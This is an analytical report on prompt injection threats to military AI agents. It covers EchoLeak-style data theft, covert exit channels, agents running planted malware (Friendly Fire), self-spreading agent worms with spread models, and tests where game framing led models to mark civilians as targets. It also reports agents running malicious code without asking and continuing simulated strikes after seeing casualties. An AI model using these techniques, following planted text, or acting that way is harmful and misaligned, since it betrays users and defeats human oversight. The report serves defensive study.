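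A company can't do this for agents that users assemble from many tools. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It let an agent open private code, publish changes, and read public bug reports that anyone could file, so a single tool met all three conditions. The warning matters for GenAI.mil, where staff with no programming experience build agents, although the data there is unclassified.

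### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an employee's email and files. In January 2025 the company Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data from it by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack in stages.

The email contained planted instructions phrased as an ordinary business request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. The instructions had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot then searched for relevant material and loaded the email into its context window along with internal documents.

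The planted text made Copilot add an image to its answer and write the most sensitive details it could see into the image's web address. Another filter was supposed to remove outside addresses, but it missed this one because it was written in an unusual format. The employee's app then tried to load the image automatically. The app blocked images from unknown sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft service that the app trusted, which delivered the stolen details to the attacker's server. The email had also told Copilot not to refer to it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

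Copilot had no tool for sending email, but data could still leave through the software that displayed its answers. A list of the agent's tools would therefore not have revealed the danger.

Microsoft finished fixing the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June, and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of injection causing data theft in a production system. Willison's examples go back to 2023, so the claim is doubtful unless it covers only attacks that need no click. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

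The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The attack hid instructions in an email for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their text. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the theft might have left no trace on the victim's network. A military that rents an agent from a company therefore needs monitoring where the agent runs as well as on its own computers.

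### What a one-way link blocks

EchoLeak would have failed on a network with no internet connection, because the request for the image could not have reached the attacker's server. Untrusted input still enters such networks because people bring in captured papers, intercepted messages and copies of web pages.

Some of this material arrives through a one-way transfer device, often called a data diode. In a common design, an optical fiber connects a light source on the outside network to a light detector on the classified one. The classified side of the link has no transmitter, so nothing can travel back along it. Most network software relies on replies, so computers at each end have to simulate the other side's part of the exchange, and the sender can't confirm over the link that a file arrived.

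This is strong protection against theft through that link, because a hijacked agent can't make a light detector transmit. But the device doesn't stop an injection from coming in, since a planted sentence crosses the link with the rest of the page. Filters placed beside the device can reject dangerous file types or strip out hidden code, but an injection may be ordinary prose. Once inside, it can still make the agent lower a grade or write a false summary, and neither requires sending data out.

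Some organizations install the device the other way round, so that a protected network can send out status reports but receive nothing. An agent that could write to those reports could leak data through the device.

### Routes out of a closed network

A classified network must share information to be of much use, so every such network has other ways for data to leave. The table lists four that a hijacked agent might use. They are inferences from how militaries share information, since no published experiment has tested them.

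| Route | How a secret could leave | What the enemy would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reports released to a lower level or to allies | The agent works the secret into a document that officials then release | A reviewer who misses it, and access to the released copy |
| Shared files | The agent copies the secret into a folder that more people can open | A stolen account or an insider with access to the folder |
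| Removable media | The agent adds the secret to files that someone carries to another network | Access to that other network |
| Messages the enemy can intercept | The agent puts the secret in a report sent by radio | Weak encryption or none |

In 2008, malicious code from a flash drive inserted into a U.S. military laptop in the Middle East spread to both classified and unclassified American systems. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the attack two years later. The code was conventional malware, but an attacker could also exploit the practice of carrying files between networks to bring in planted text or take out stolen data.

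Information shared with allies may be a patient attacker's most promising route to American secrets. When DefenseScoop asked about the Pentagon's plan to use AI in classification, Josh Wallin, a fellow at CNAS, worried that software might mislabel secrets and share them by accident, and that an adversary who couldn't break into American systems might get the information from a partner with weaker security.

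The pilot uses the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment, which officials hope will become the Pentagon's single reference for original classification decisions. If planted text could make such a system give a document too low a classification, authorized people might release it themselves. The Pentagon has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages, so people could not recheck every label. It is not known which models the pilot will use or whether any will act as agents, so this attack is only a possibility.

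A very narrow exit can be enough for a short secret. Suppose an injection made an agent choose one of 16 stock phrases in each routine report, according to a code the enemy knew. To locate a headquarters to within a 100-meter square somewhere in a 100-kilometer square, the enemy has to pick out one of a million squares. Five reports would do it, because

$$16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

At the same rate of 4 bits per report, a one-megabyte file (8 million bits) would take two million reports. The calculation favors the attacker by assuming that the agent follows the code without error and that the enemy gets every report. It still shows why a control that stops bulk copying may not protect a single location or date.

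### Assembling a secret from harmless parts

Several documents together can reveal what none reveals alone. A fuel order, a notice canceling leave, a request for extra blood at a field hospital and a survey of a bridge might show where and when an army plans to attack. Security officials call this aggregation, and American rules let them classify a compilation even if every item is unclassified. Wallin warned that faster declassification could similarly let an adversary piece together a secret from separately released data.

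With an agent, the piecing together can happen on the defender's own computers. A thousand documents contain

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

possible pairs, far more than an analyst could compare by hand. An agent doesn't have to compare them all either. It can search for each unit, place and date that it comes across, and follow the connections in minutes.

Access rules often apply to one document at a time, so an agent that is allowed to open a fuel order, a leave notice, a hospital request and a bridge survey doesn't break them by combining the four. The agent's conclusion may be more sensitive than any of the sources, but that conclusion has no classification label until someone assigns one.

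The attacker doesn't need to know which documents exist. In EchoLeak, the planted text relied on Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details. An attacker could likewise use an injection to request an army's next move without naming a file, and the answer might fit in one sentence, short enough to send through a channel that carries little data. But the agent might guess wrong, and an enemy who received only that sentence would have trouble checking it.

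Restricting each agent to a few sources would reduce this risk. But intelligence agents are useful because they notice connections that a busy analyst would miss, and with only a few sources they would miss many of those connections too.

### Running the enemy's program

Agents that look after networks can read data, and may also be able to run commands, change settings or disconnect a computer. Many of them examine hostile material as part of their job.

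In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the AI industry, published an experiment called Friendly Fire. It tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on a common defensive task in which a user asks the agent to check someone else's software for security problems before relying on it.

The researchers took a copy of geopy, a free library for looking up locations, and added a disguised malicious program. They also edited the documentation to recommend a security check that secretly started the program. Then they asked each agent, in one sentence, to perform security testing. The agents found the check, examined it, judged it safe and ran it without asking the user, which started the malicious program on the computer hosting the agent.

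Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex ran with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in a standard mode in which an AI reviewer approves commands it classifies as safe, and riskier ones need human approval. Companies offer these modes because an agent that stops for permission at every step can't complete a long task unattended.

The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other three models without changes. In some runs Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the official library, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match the source code it supposedly came from. Both ran the program anyway. These models already had the evidence they needed to stop, so more information might not have helped.

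Like the false handling rule in the captured crate, the planted documentation gave friendly advice about the task. A blunter attack was less successful. AI Now describes a programmer who was tired of AI coding agents and hid an order in a software testing tool telling them to delete code. Claude Code detected the order and stopped, but some other agents did not.

AI Now reports that the attack worked repeatedly but gives no success rate, so its result can't be compared with the benchmark figures for injections. The test ended once the program was running. The program did not escape from a sandbox, gain extra permissions or move to other computers. In a well-sealed environment with no secrets, the attacker would have gained little. All four models have since been replaced by newer ones, which might do better.

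### Attacks on AI security tools

A security agent can also encounter planted text on a computer it is investigating. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this on CAI, a framework for agents that probe other systems for weaknesses. They pointed an agent at a web server they controlled, where a page contained a command disguised as evidence of a security flaw. The agent decoded the command and prepared to run it. Running it would have given the server's owner control of the agent's computer, but the researchers stopped the agent before it did so, less than 20 seconds after it first contacted the server.

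All 14 versions of the attack worked against agents without the new defenses. In one, the agent sent the server its computer's settings, including a secret access key. CAI already marked text from outside servers as data, but the agent followed the planted instructions. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning suspect that the marks made the text look more trustworthy. That would be hard to prove from these tests, but the failure fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely only weakly on source labels.

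The planted command looked like part of the agent's job, because a tool built to hunt for security flaws is supposed to decode suspicious text and try out what it finds.

After the researchers added four layers of defense, none of the 14 attacks succeeded. The defenses added less than 12 milliseconds of delay and caused false alarms less than 0.1% of the time. These are good results, but Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the defenses. An attacker who adapted to the defenses would probably do better, as adaptive attackers did against the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested.

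### Project Griffin

The Army wants agents that would defend its networks by reading sensor feeds, separating real threats from false alarms and carrying out defensive actions. Project Griffin is a pilot program for this, and DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) described the Army's request to industry in August. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, said the agents would respond together with a human operator, or perhaps in the future on their own.

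The Army has good reason to want AI agents that read its network sensor data, since the sensors produce more than analysts can follow and attackers increasingly use AI. But someone who breaks into a network can write some of that data by choosing file names, account names and the text of web requests, which sensors may copy into their logs. If an agent reads those logs, the intruder can put text in its context window without guessing what the agent will search for.

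An enemy could use this access in at least two ways. Planted text might lead the agent to dismiss a real intrusion as a false alarm and do nothing. It might also cause the Army's own defenses to do damage, by leading the agent to treat a healthy computer as infected and disconnect it, perhaps while a headquarters needed it.

Friendly Fire and the CAI study make these attacks plausible but do not show that they would work on Griffin. The agents in those studies could run almost any command, while Griffin's would act through existing security products such as Microsoft Defender, which might limit them to fewer actions. The Army has described only what it wants to buy, so outsiders have no finished system to test.

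Its request includes several safeguards. Administrators would set how confident an agent must be before it takes certain actions, and a log would record everything it did. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions within seconds, and an undo function would reverse commands the agent had already given. The undo function could reconnect a healthy computer but not recover the lost time. Neither function would help if the agent had dismissed a real intrusion, because there would be no action to stop or undo. The confidence thresholds would help only if planted text couldn't change the agent's confidence, and it might be able to change a language model's estimate of its own confidence.

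Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defenses, told companies at an August conference that the agents must not give attackers a new way in. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Sok said.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of the company's AI tools during the break-in. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The case is a useful comparison because the attackers apparently worked for a state and spent months preparing.

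The Binance hack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered programming tool, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). Binance caught the infection and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer worked with. In September they lured another engineer into a fake job interview with a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reported that the hackers were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft.

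The hackers used the AI tool to reach more computers. Constantin does not explain what the tool did for them or mention prompt injection. The hackers may have planted text for the tool to read, or they may have typed requests through the engineer's account, in which case the tool could have worked as designed but for the wrong person. The second explanation is simpler, since the hackers already controlled the engineer's computer, but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

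AI was less central to the Binance theft than some coverage suggests. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were* Vibe Coding, blames programming with AI. The engineer in June wanted an AI coding tool, but a tampered copy of an ordinary installation program infected the computer. Ori Segal, a security executive interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, argued that the only novelty was the use of the victim's own AI and that the other steps needed no AI. Segal listed reused credentials and an overly broad permission among the ordinary weaknesses behind the theft.

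An intruder who took over a soldier's laptop on a military network could use its access to an agent to ask for files directly. A filter that checked only captured documents and web pages would not examine the request.

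## Can an injection spread from one military agent to others?

Since 2024, researchers have made injections spread from agent to agent in simulations and closed test networks, sometimes until nearly every agent carried the planted text. There is no publicly known case of this on a military network. The risk there depends mostly on how many agents read one another's output and how readily each one accepts what it reads.

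### Text that gets itself copied

Suppose the agent that sorts the captured crate writes a daily summary, and planning agents in other units read it. A planted page that makes the first agent write something false can mislead every planner, but the attack reaches only the agents that the false statement reaches. An injection spreads when it also makes the agent copy the injected instruction into whatever it writes. The planning agents then read the instruction in the summary, and any planner that follows it copies it into its own plans and messages.

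If an injection can spread between agents, the enemy only has to reach the first one. This matters because the agent that reads enemy documents may have few permissions, while an agent with more useful permissions may read only internal reports. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, point out that self-spreading text might be the only way to reach the agent with more useful permissions.

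*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists three conditions for an injection to spread between agents: they exchange messages, they trust each other's messages, and nothing checks the text on the way. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes instructions that replicate even when agents don't write to each other directly, through a shared message history or through memory that agents save and reload.

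*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a different threat, a program that uses its own language model to break into other computers through software vulnerabilities.

### Three demonstrations from 2024

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built Morris II, a worm that targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up related ones when drafting a reply. An email containing malicious instructions made the assistant copy those instructions into its draft, along with private details from other messages. The recipient's assistant stored that email too, so the cycle could repeat.

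The test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarizes the results in the paper's revised version. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. In a test of 20 successive hops, the text continued to copy itself and cause harm nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

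*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) attacked small teams of agents that passed work from one to the next. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, a self-copying injection spread past the second agent, while one that did not copy itself rarely did. The injection succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though GPT-4o recognized attacks more often, because GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to garble the text or fail at the task.

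They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that chatted in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The injection reached all 10 agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 turns, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. Each agent recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from a language model. Unless the planted text also manipulated that model into giving it a high score, the spread died out after three turns.

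Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, spread an injection through an image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs and showed each other pictures from their albums. One picture carried a pattern that made an agent choose it for the next chat and give harmful answers. The researchers put this picture in one agent's album, and it reached nearly all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Every agent ran the same small model, LLaVA-1.5, and the researchers had computed the pattern to work on that model.

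### The stages of a "promptware" attack

Schneier and colleagues use the word "promptware" for planted prompts that behave like malicious software and divide an attack into seven stages. The last column applies these stages to the captured crate.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context window | The agent opens the enemy's page |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its limits | A false reason persuades the agent to query a restricted database |
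| Reconnaissance | The model finds out what it can reach | The agent lists its databases and contacts |
| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | The agent copies it into its notes |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | The agent checks a web page for updates |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents or systems | The daily summary carries the text to a planning agent |
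| Actions on objective | The attack does its harm | A planning agent drops a warning from its report |

Attackers can skip or merge stages. The command and control stage, for example, requires persistence and an agent that fetches material from the internet, so it would fail on a closed network. An enemy could still put new instructions in papers left for capture, but they would reach the agent slowly and unpredictably.

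The paper covers 36 studies and incidents between February 2023 and January 2026. At least 21 went through four or more stages, according to its abstract. The introduction gives the number as 15, but the table of cases supports the higher figure. Eleven cases involved lateral movement, all of them after 2023, though several only moved between applications on one device. The paper classes three cases as worms: Morris II, Prompt Infection and AgentHopper. AgentHopper spread between coding assistants through shared code.

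Lateral movement changes the arithmetic of defense. As Schneier and colleagues put it, one successful injection can compromise *n* systems instead of one.

### A simple model of spread

If each compromised agent reaches $c$ others, and each of those adopts the instruction with probability $p$, then the average number of new cases per compromised agent is

$$R = cp.$$

Suppose $p = 0.2$, roughly the rate per message in the Morris II configuration. If each agent reaches eight others, $R = 1.6$. One case leads to 1.6 on average, those lead to 2.56, and the tenth generation alone has about 110. If each agent reaches only four others, $R = 0.8$ and the spread dies out. The average total, counting the first agent, is

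$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5.$$

Five cases can still be serious if one of them is an agent with access to secrets.

An $R$ above 1 does not guarantee an outbreak either, since the first agent may happen to convert nobody. Let $q$ be the chance that the spread from one agent dies out. Each of its eight contacts either rejects the instruction or accepts it and starts a chain that dies out in turn, so

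$$q = (0.8 + 0.2q)^8,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.3$. An enemy who compromised three agents independently would cut the chance of failure to under 3%.

The model treats all agents as alike. If half of the eight contacts ran an AI model that never accepted the instruction, $R$ would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. The calculation also allows each pair of agents only one contact. Five independent messages, each with a 20% chance of success, would convert an agent 67% of the time and raise $R$ to about 5.4. Growth slows once most of an agent's contacts already carry the text, which is why the simulated towns filled quickly at first and then leveled off.

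Memory and cleanup matter as well, because an agent that keeps the instruction can go on spreading it. Gu and colleagues include this in their model. If $x$ is the share of agents carrying the image, $\beta$ the chance of passing it on in a chat, and $\gamma$ the chance of losing it in each round, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\beta x(1-x)}{2} - \gamma x.$$

The image dies out if $\beta \le 2\gamma$. The factor of 2 is there because only the agent asking the questions can pass the image on, and an agent has that role half the time. With $\beta = 0.2$, defenders would have to clean at least 10% of the affected agents every round. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defense that meets this condition.

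### Tests on newer agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, a widely used open-source program for running a personal agent. The attacking agent had up to three attempts per trial. A trial succeeded if the target agent saved the planted text in its own settings, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Of 2,250 trials, 63% succeeded, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

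Zhang and colleagues assumed five contacts per agent, estimated $R$ at 2.0 to 4.2, and projected that the attack could take over most of a population of 40,000 agents. Both results depend on the assumed number of contacts, and the test network was closed and quiet. On real channels, other messages would compete for the agents' attention and people might notice strange requests.

The attack also weakened when agents had to write out the instruction themselves. Over several hops, a coordinator's order turned into a colleague's suggestion, and chains averaged 3.0 of a possible five hops. Chains averaged 4.1 hops when agents passed on a web link and 4.8 when they recommended a malicious add-on, since neither required a model to reproduce the instruction's text.

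In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) planted text designed to survive summarizing and paraphrasing. It spread over three hops within each of three agent frameworks, and also from one framework to another. An agent with few permissions passed it to one that could run commands, which then ran commands for the attacker. The test used only GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were small and already old, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models.

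Papadopoulos and colleagues got more mixed results. They used a language model to rewrite messages repeatedly, keeping the versions that spread best. In teams of six coding agents, a message promoting AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. It spread much less when it had to pass through a single agent to reach the rest.

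A separate test used pairs of agents that met briefly and then lost their chat history. Here the messages called for a specific action, such as deleting a user's files, and spread at a fairly steady rate over many hops. Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Haiku 4.5, so a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions stopped nearly all of the spread, and the researchers failed to evolve messages that got past the warning. Some warned agents persuaded compromised ones to delete the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited".

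Warnings worked less well in the AgentWorm test, where the strongest one cut the attack's success rate only from 65% to 37%. That warning was about changes to an agent's settings, and the attack was disguised as routine setup. The agents also kept the warning and the planted text in the same file, and often followed whichever was more specific. A warning is easy to add and worth including, but this result is a good reason not to rely on one.

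Current models may make $p$ much lower. At the 0.1% measured for Claude Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, each agent would have to reach more than a thousand others to sustain the spread, though a stronger attacker or an older model would raise $p$.

### Combat clouds

A combat cloud is a network that shares data and tasks among sensors, command posts and weapons. The experiments above used email, chat and code, so they provide only indirect evidence of how an injection would travel through one.

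An injection spreads most easily through free-text reports, because an agent can copy any sentence into them and readers expect them to contain recommendations. It can spread similarly through shared memory. If several agents add notes to one file on an enemy brigade, an instruction planted in that file can reach all of them, as well as agents that join the task weeks later.

Fixed-format tactical messages are poorly suited to carrying instructions. A typical message has fields for an object's position, speed and identity, and a field that accepts only a number can't hold a written instruction. A hijacked agent could still send a false position, which other agents would pass on as fact. This would deceive them with false data without spreading the injection. Some formats also have a line for remarks, and staffs often use text chat alongside them, so an injection could still spread through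 free text.

The network's shape matters as much as the format. Reports usually go up to a few headquarters, so text planted in a low-level report may have to survive several steps. With a 20% chance at each step, it would get through three steps 0.8% of the time. Headquarters then send summaries and orders down to many units. If agents in 50 units read the same summary and each had a 5% chance of adopting an instruction in it, 2.5 would do so on average. An agent that writes for many readers therefore needs more protection than its own permissions would suggest.

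An injection may spread between robots that share a planner even if they exchange no messages. Nagaraja and colleagues tested planted notices in a simulated kitchen where a single call to the language model chose actions for every robot on a team, so text planted in one robot's observations could affect its teammates. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. A drone swarm with one central planner could have the same weakness.

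### Allied networks and shared models

An injection could cross from one country's network to another's in a shared report, but a release officer might remove it, and translation or summarizing might weaken it. Zha and Wang's results suggest that a careful attacker could design an injection to survive summarizing. Using different agent software in each country would not be enough protection, since their attack crossed frameworks without changes.

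Using different models should help more, because some models refuse instructions that others accept. If every ally bought the same model, an enemy could perfect one wording and use it against all of them. But variety also gives the enemy more models to try for the first injection, and the weakest may belong to an ally with access to valuable shared reports. Each model also needs its own testing.

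Allies that train a model together could also end up with the same weaknesses. In federated learning, each country trains a copy on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes four dangers: a member could extract secrets from the shared model, benefit from it without contributing real data, plant blind spots in it, or fill it with false information.

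Lee and colleagues' paper is a perspective with no experiment, so it shows how such attacks might work but not how likely they are. They use "prompt injection" broadly enough to include data poisoning. The attacker in their scenarios is a dishonest or compromised member of the alliance, and the falsehoods spread through the shared model's parameters without any agent having to read another's messages. They propose wargames in which some models attack the shared model and others defend it, with military experts checking the results.

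### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

No military case is known, so the closest real-world evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts at self-spreading messages there, but no sign that any had spread very successfully. They also had trouble getting messages to spread in their own imitation of the site, because agents distrusted posts from strangers and unrelated posts diluted the message.

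That finding is less reassuring for military networks than for open social networks. Agents in the same study were more likely to adopt an instruction when it came in a direct message than when the setting appeared to be social media. An agent might scrutinize a report even less if it came from another unit's agent on an official channel with few other messages.

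## Could manipulated inputs cause friendly fire, civilian deaths or escalation?

Manipulated inputs could contribute to friendly fire, civilian deaths and escalation, but an injection could cause a death only if other safeguards failed along with the agent. No publicly known death or military crisis has resulted from an injection. The evidence comes from accidents in which weapons received wrong data without enemy involvement, and from tests of how models respond to false or conflicting information.

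### Four paths from input to harm

The table lists what must go wrong after planted material has changed an agent's output. All three conditions in a row have to hold.

| Path | What the agent must be able to do | Missing cross-check | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly or protected object gets a hostile label | Write to a map or target list that others use | Nobody compares the label with current records of friendly forces and protected sites | Someone approves a strike because of the label |
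| A warning or no-strike entry disappears | Filter or summarize warnings, or edit the list | Nobody looks at the original | Planners treat the lack of a warning as clearance |
| A sensor or weapon goes elsewhere | Give it tasks | No fixed limit on where it may go | The operator approves the change or doesn't notice it |
| Several sources build up a false provocation | Combine reports into a warning for commanders | No source is beyond the enemy's influence | Leaders respond with force before checking |

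Let $A$ mean that the agent adopts the planted input, $M$ that the cross-check misses the error, and $H$ that people act on it. The chance of harm per attempt is then

$$P(A) \times P(M \mid A) \times P(H \mid A, M).$$

If 1% of attempts worked on the agent, the cross-check missed 20% of the resulting errors, and an officer approved half of those, one attempt in 1,000 would cause harm. But a forgery good enough to pass the cross-check may also fool the officer. If the officer relied only on the database used for the cross-check and approved everything that passed, the figure would double to one in 500.

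False information can lead an agent to mislabel a site even if it contains no planted instructions. For example, a captured list of enemy command posts might include the address of an ally's field hospital. An agent that can write to a shared map could then mark the hospital as hostile, and a pilot would see the symbol but not the document it came from. Targeting staffs normally check such entries against the positions of their own forces and a no-strike list of places they may not attack, such as hospitals and schools. The deception works only if those records are wrong or nobody checks them.

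Suppressing a warning requires the agent to have the least privilege. An agent that only summarizes could be manipulated into leaving out the one sentence that identifies a building as a school. It could also give a low grade to a page warning of an ambush, and the enemy could then kill the troops who drive into it. However, the attacker can't choose the target this way, because someone must already be planning to strike that building or drive down that road.

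An attacker can divert a sensor only if the manipulated agent can task it. Moving a camera may be enough, since a drone watching an empty field can't film troops crossing a river. Burbano and colleagues used a sign to divert a simulated drone, so diverting small drones is plausible. Diverting a weapon is much less plausible for now, because no publicly known military agent can task weapons.

A false provocation takes more preparation. The enemy, or a third country that wants two others to fight, might plant a forged mobilization order, posts about troop trains and a fake radio message. If the agent treated the three reports as independent, and each multiplied the odds of an attack by five, together they would multiply the odds by 125 and raise its estimate of the probability from 0.1% to about 11%. If the agent knew that one author had written all three, it should count them as one report,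 which would raise the estimate to only 0.5%.

A human check may not help if the person reads the same sources as the agent. Hershkovitz (2026) warns in *Data Poisoning Primer* that analysts and AI systems can reason from the same corrupted material. The memorandum is about poisoned data, but the point also applies to reports planted for an agent to read.

### How wrong data reached weapons in past accidents

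The accidents below show how later safeguards can fail once a system contains an error, though none of them involved an injection attack.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system mistook both planes for missiles. The battery that shot down the Tornado received no signal identifying the plane as friendly, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. People were in the loop both times, but according to CNAS, automation contributed to their failure to understand how the system worked.

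The crews were judging a label with information from the same system that had produced it. Someone in that position can approve a strike without independently checking the target. The shootings show how a false label could lead to a launch, but not that an injection could create one, because the Patriot had no language model and could not have followed a written order.

After the second shooting, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. An enemy might value that shutdown more than the loss of the aircraft. One friendly-fire death traced to a manipulated agent could lead commanders to switch off many agents that were working properly.

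People also make such mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the U.S.-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a girls' elementary school beside a military complex in the city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other reports put the number of children killed at 123 or more. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the number of targets struck reached 13,000 after a month.

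The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation that also mentions old satellite images and staff cuts. The headline overstates that reporting, which treats AI as one of several causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

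It is also unclear what part, if any, a language model played. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that language models helped identify and prioritize targets in Iran, but Maven was a working targeting platform years before it included a language model. In *Measuring the Machines that Kill*, the commentator benvanroo says the more likely cause is outdated information about a target on a military installation.

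If the press reports are right, the Minab strike began with an old record that nobody corrected. A forged record could cause a strike in the same way, since software that finds and ranks targets quickly will also process a wrong target quickly. Warnings were reportedly ignored, so an attacker might not have to suppress them. But the strike offers little evidence of how easily an enemy could get a false entry into a target database, which is probably the hardest step.

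More errors are likely to get through when there are many targets. If one entry in 1,000 were wrong, a list of 13,000 would contain 13 errors. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that forces demand new targets faster as a war goes on and they use up the targets they prepared. O'Connor reports that by July the American commander in the region had told Washington that the list for Iran was mostly exhausted. A planted document that seemed to reveal a new target could be especially tempting at that point.

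Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed reviewing the intelligence behind the Minab strike. If a similar delay followed a prompt injection, the planted document could stay in use and affect other decisions.

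### How false context changes a model's choices

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests in which models marked targets in drone and satellite images. In some tests, the researchers told the models that the task was a game. The table's drone image results come from Wilkins' *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026), and its results for satellite images of Minab come from EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). The Minab images predate the strike, and each model had 32 trials per condition.

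| Test | Model | Without game framing | With game framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone images: selected at least one target | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Drone images: selected at least one target | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Minab images: marked the school | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Minab images: marked the school | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| Minab images: marked the school | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
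| Minab images: marked the school | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The false premise made a large difference only for models that had held back without it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was one trial. GPT-6 Astra seldom selected any target in the drone images, so its zero for the school may mean that it refused the task, not that it recognized a school. If so, its refusals would no longer protect the school once someone gave the model a reason to cooperate.

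In a separate test, models reported whether people were visible in drone images, and a simulated strike followed each positive report. Most models continued after seeing the casualties. GPT-6 Astra went through all 30 locations even though images of the aftermath followed 20 of its reports. An agent acting on false information might therefore continue after the harm becomes visible.

The researchers supplied the false premise themselves, in the prompt or by altering the images, so they tested misuse by an operator, not injection by an enemy. But an enemy could try a similar premise, since one of the most widely successful attacks in Gray Swan's contest imitated the control panel of a simulation. No published study has combined that kind of injection with a targeting task.

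Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy or performance in real American military workflows, and it did not ask models to make strike decisions, which they typically refuse to do. According to EconoTimes, slow responses and limited onboard computing make these models impractical for live targeting. But a developer could use them to label footage for training a smaller targeting system, and their mistakes could then affect a weapon that carries no language model.

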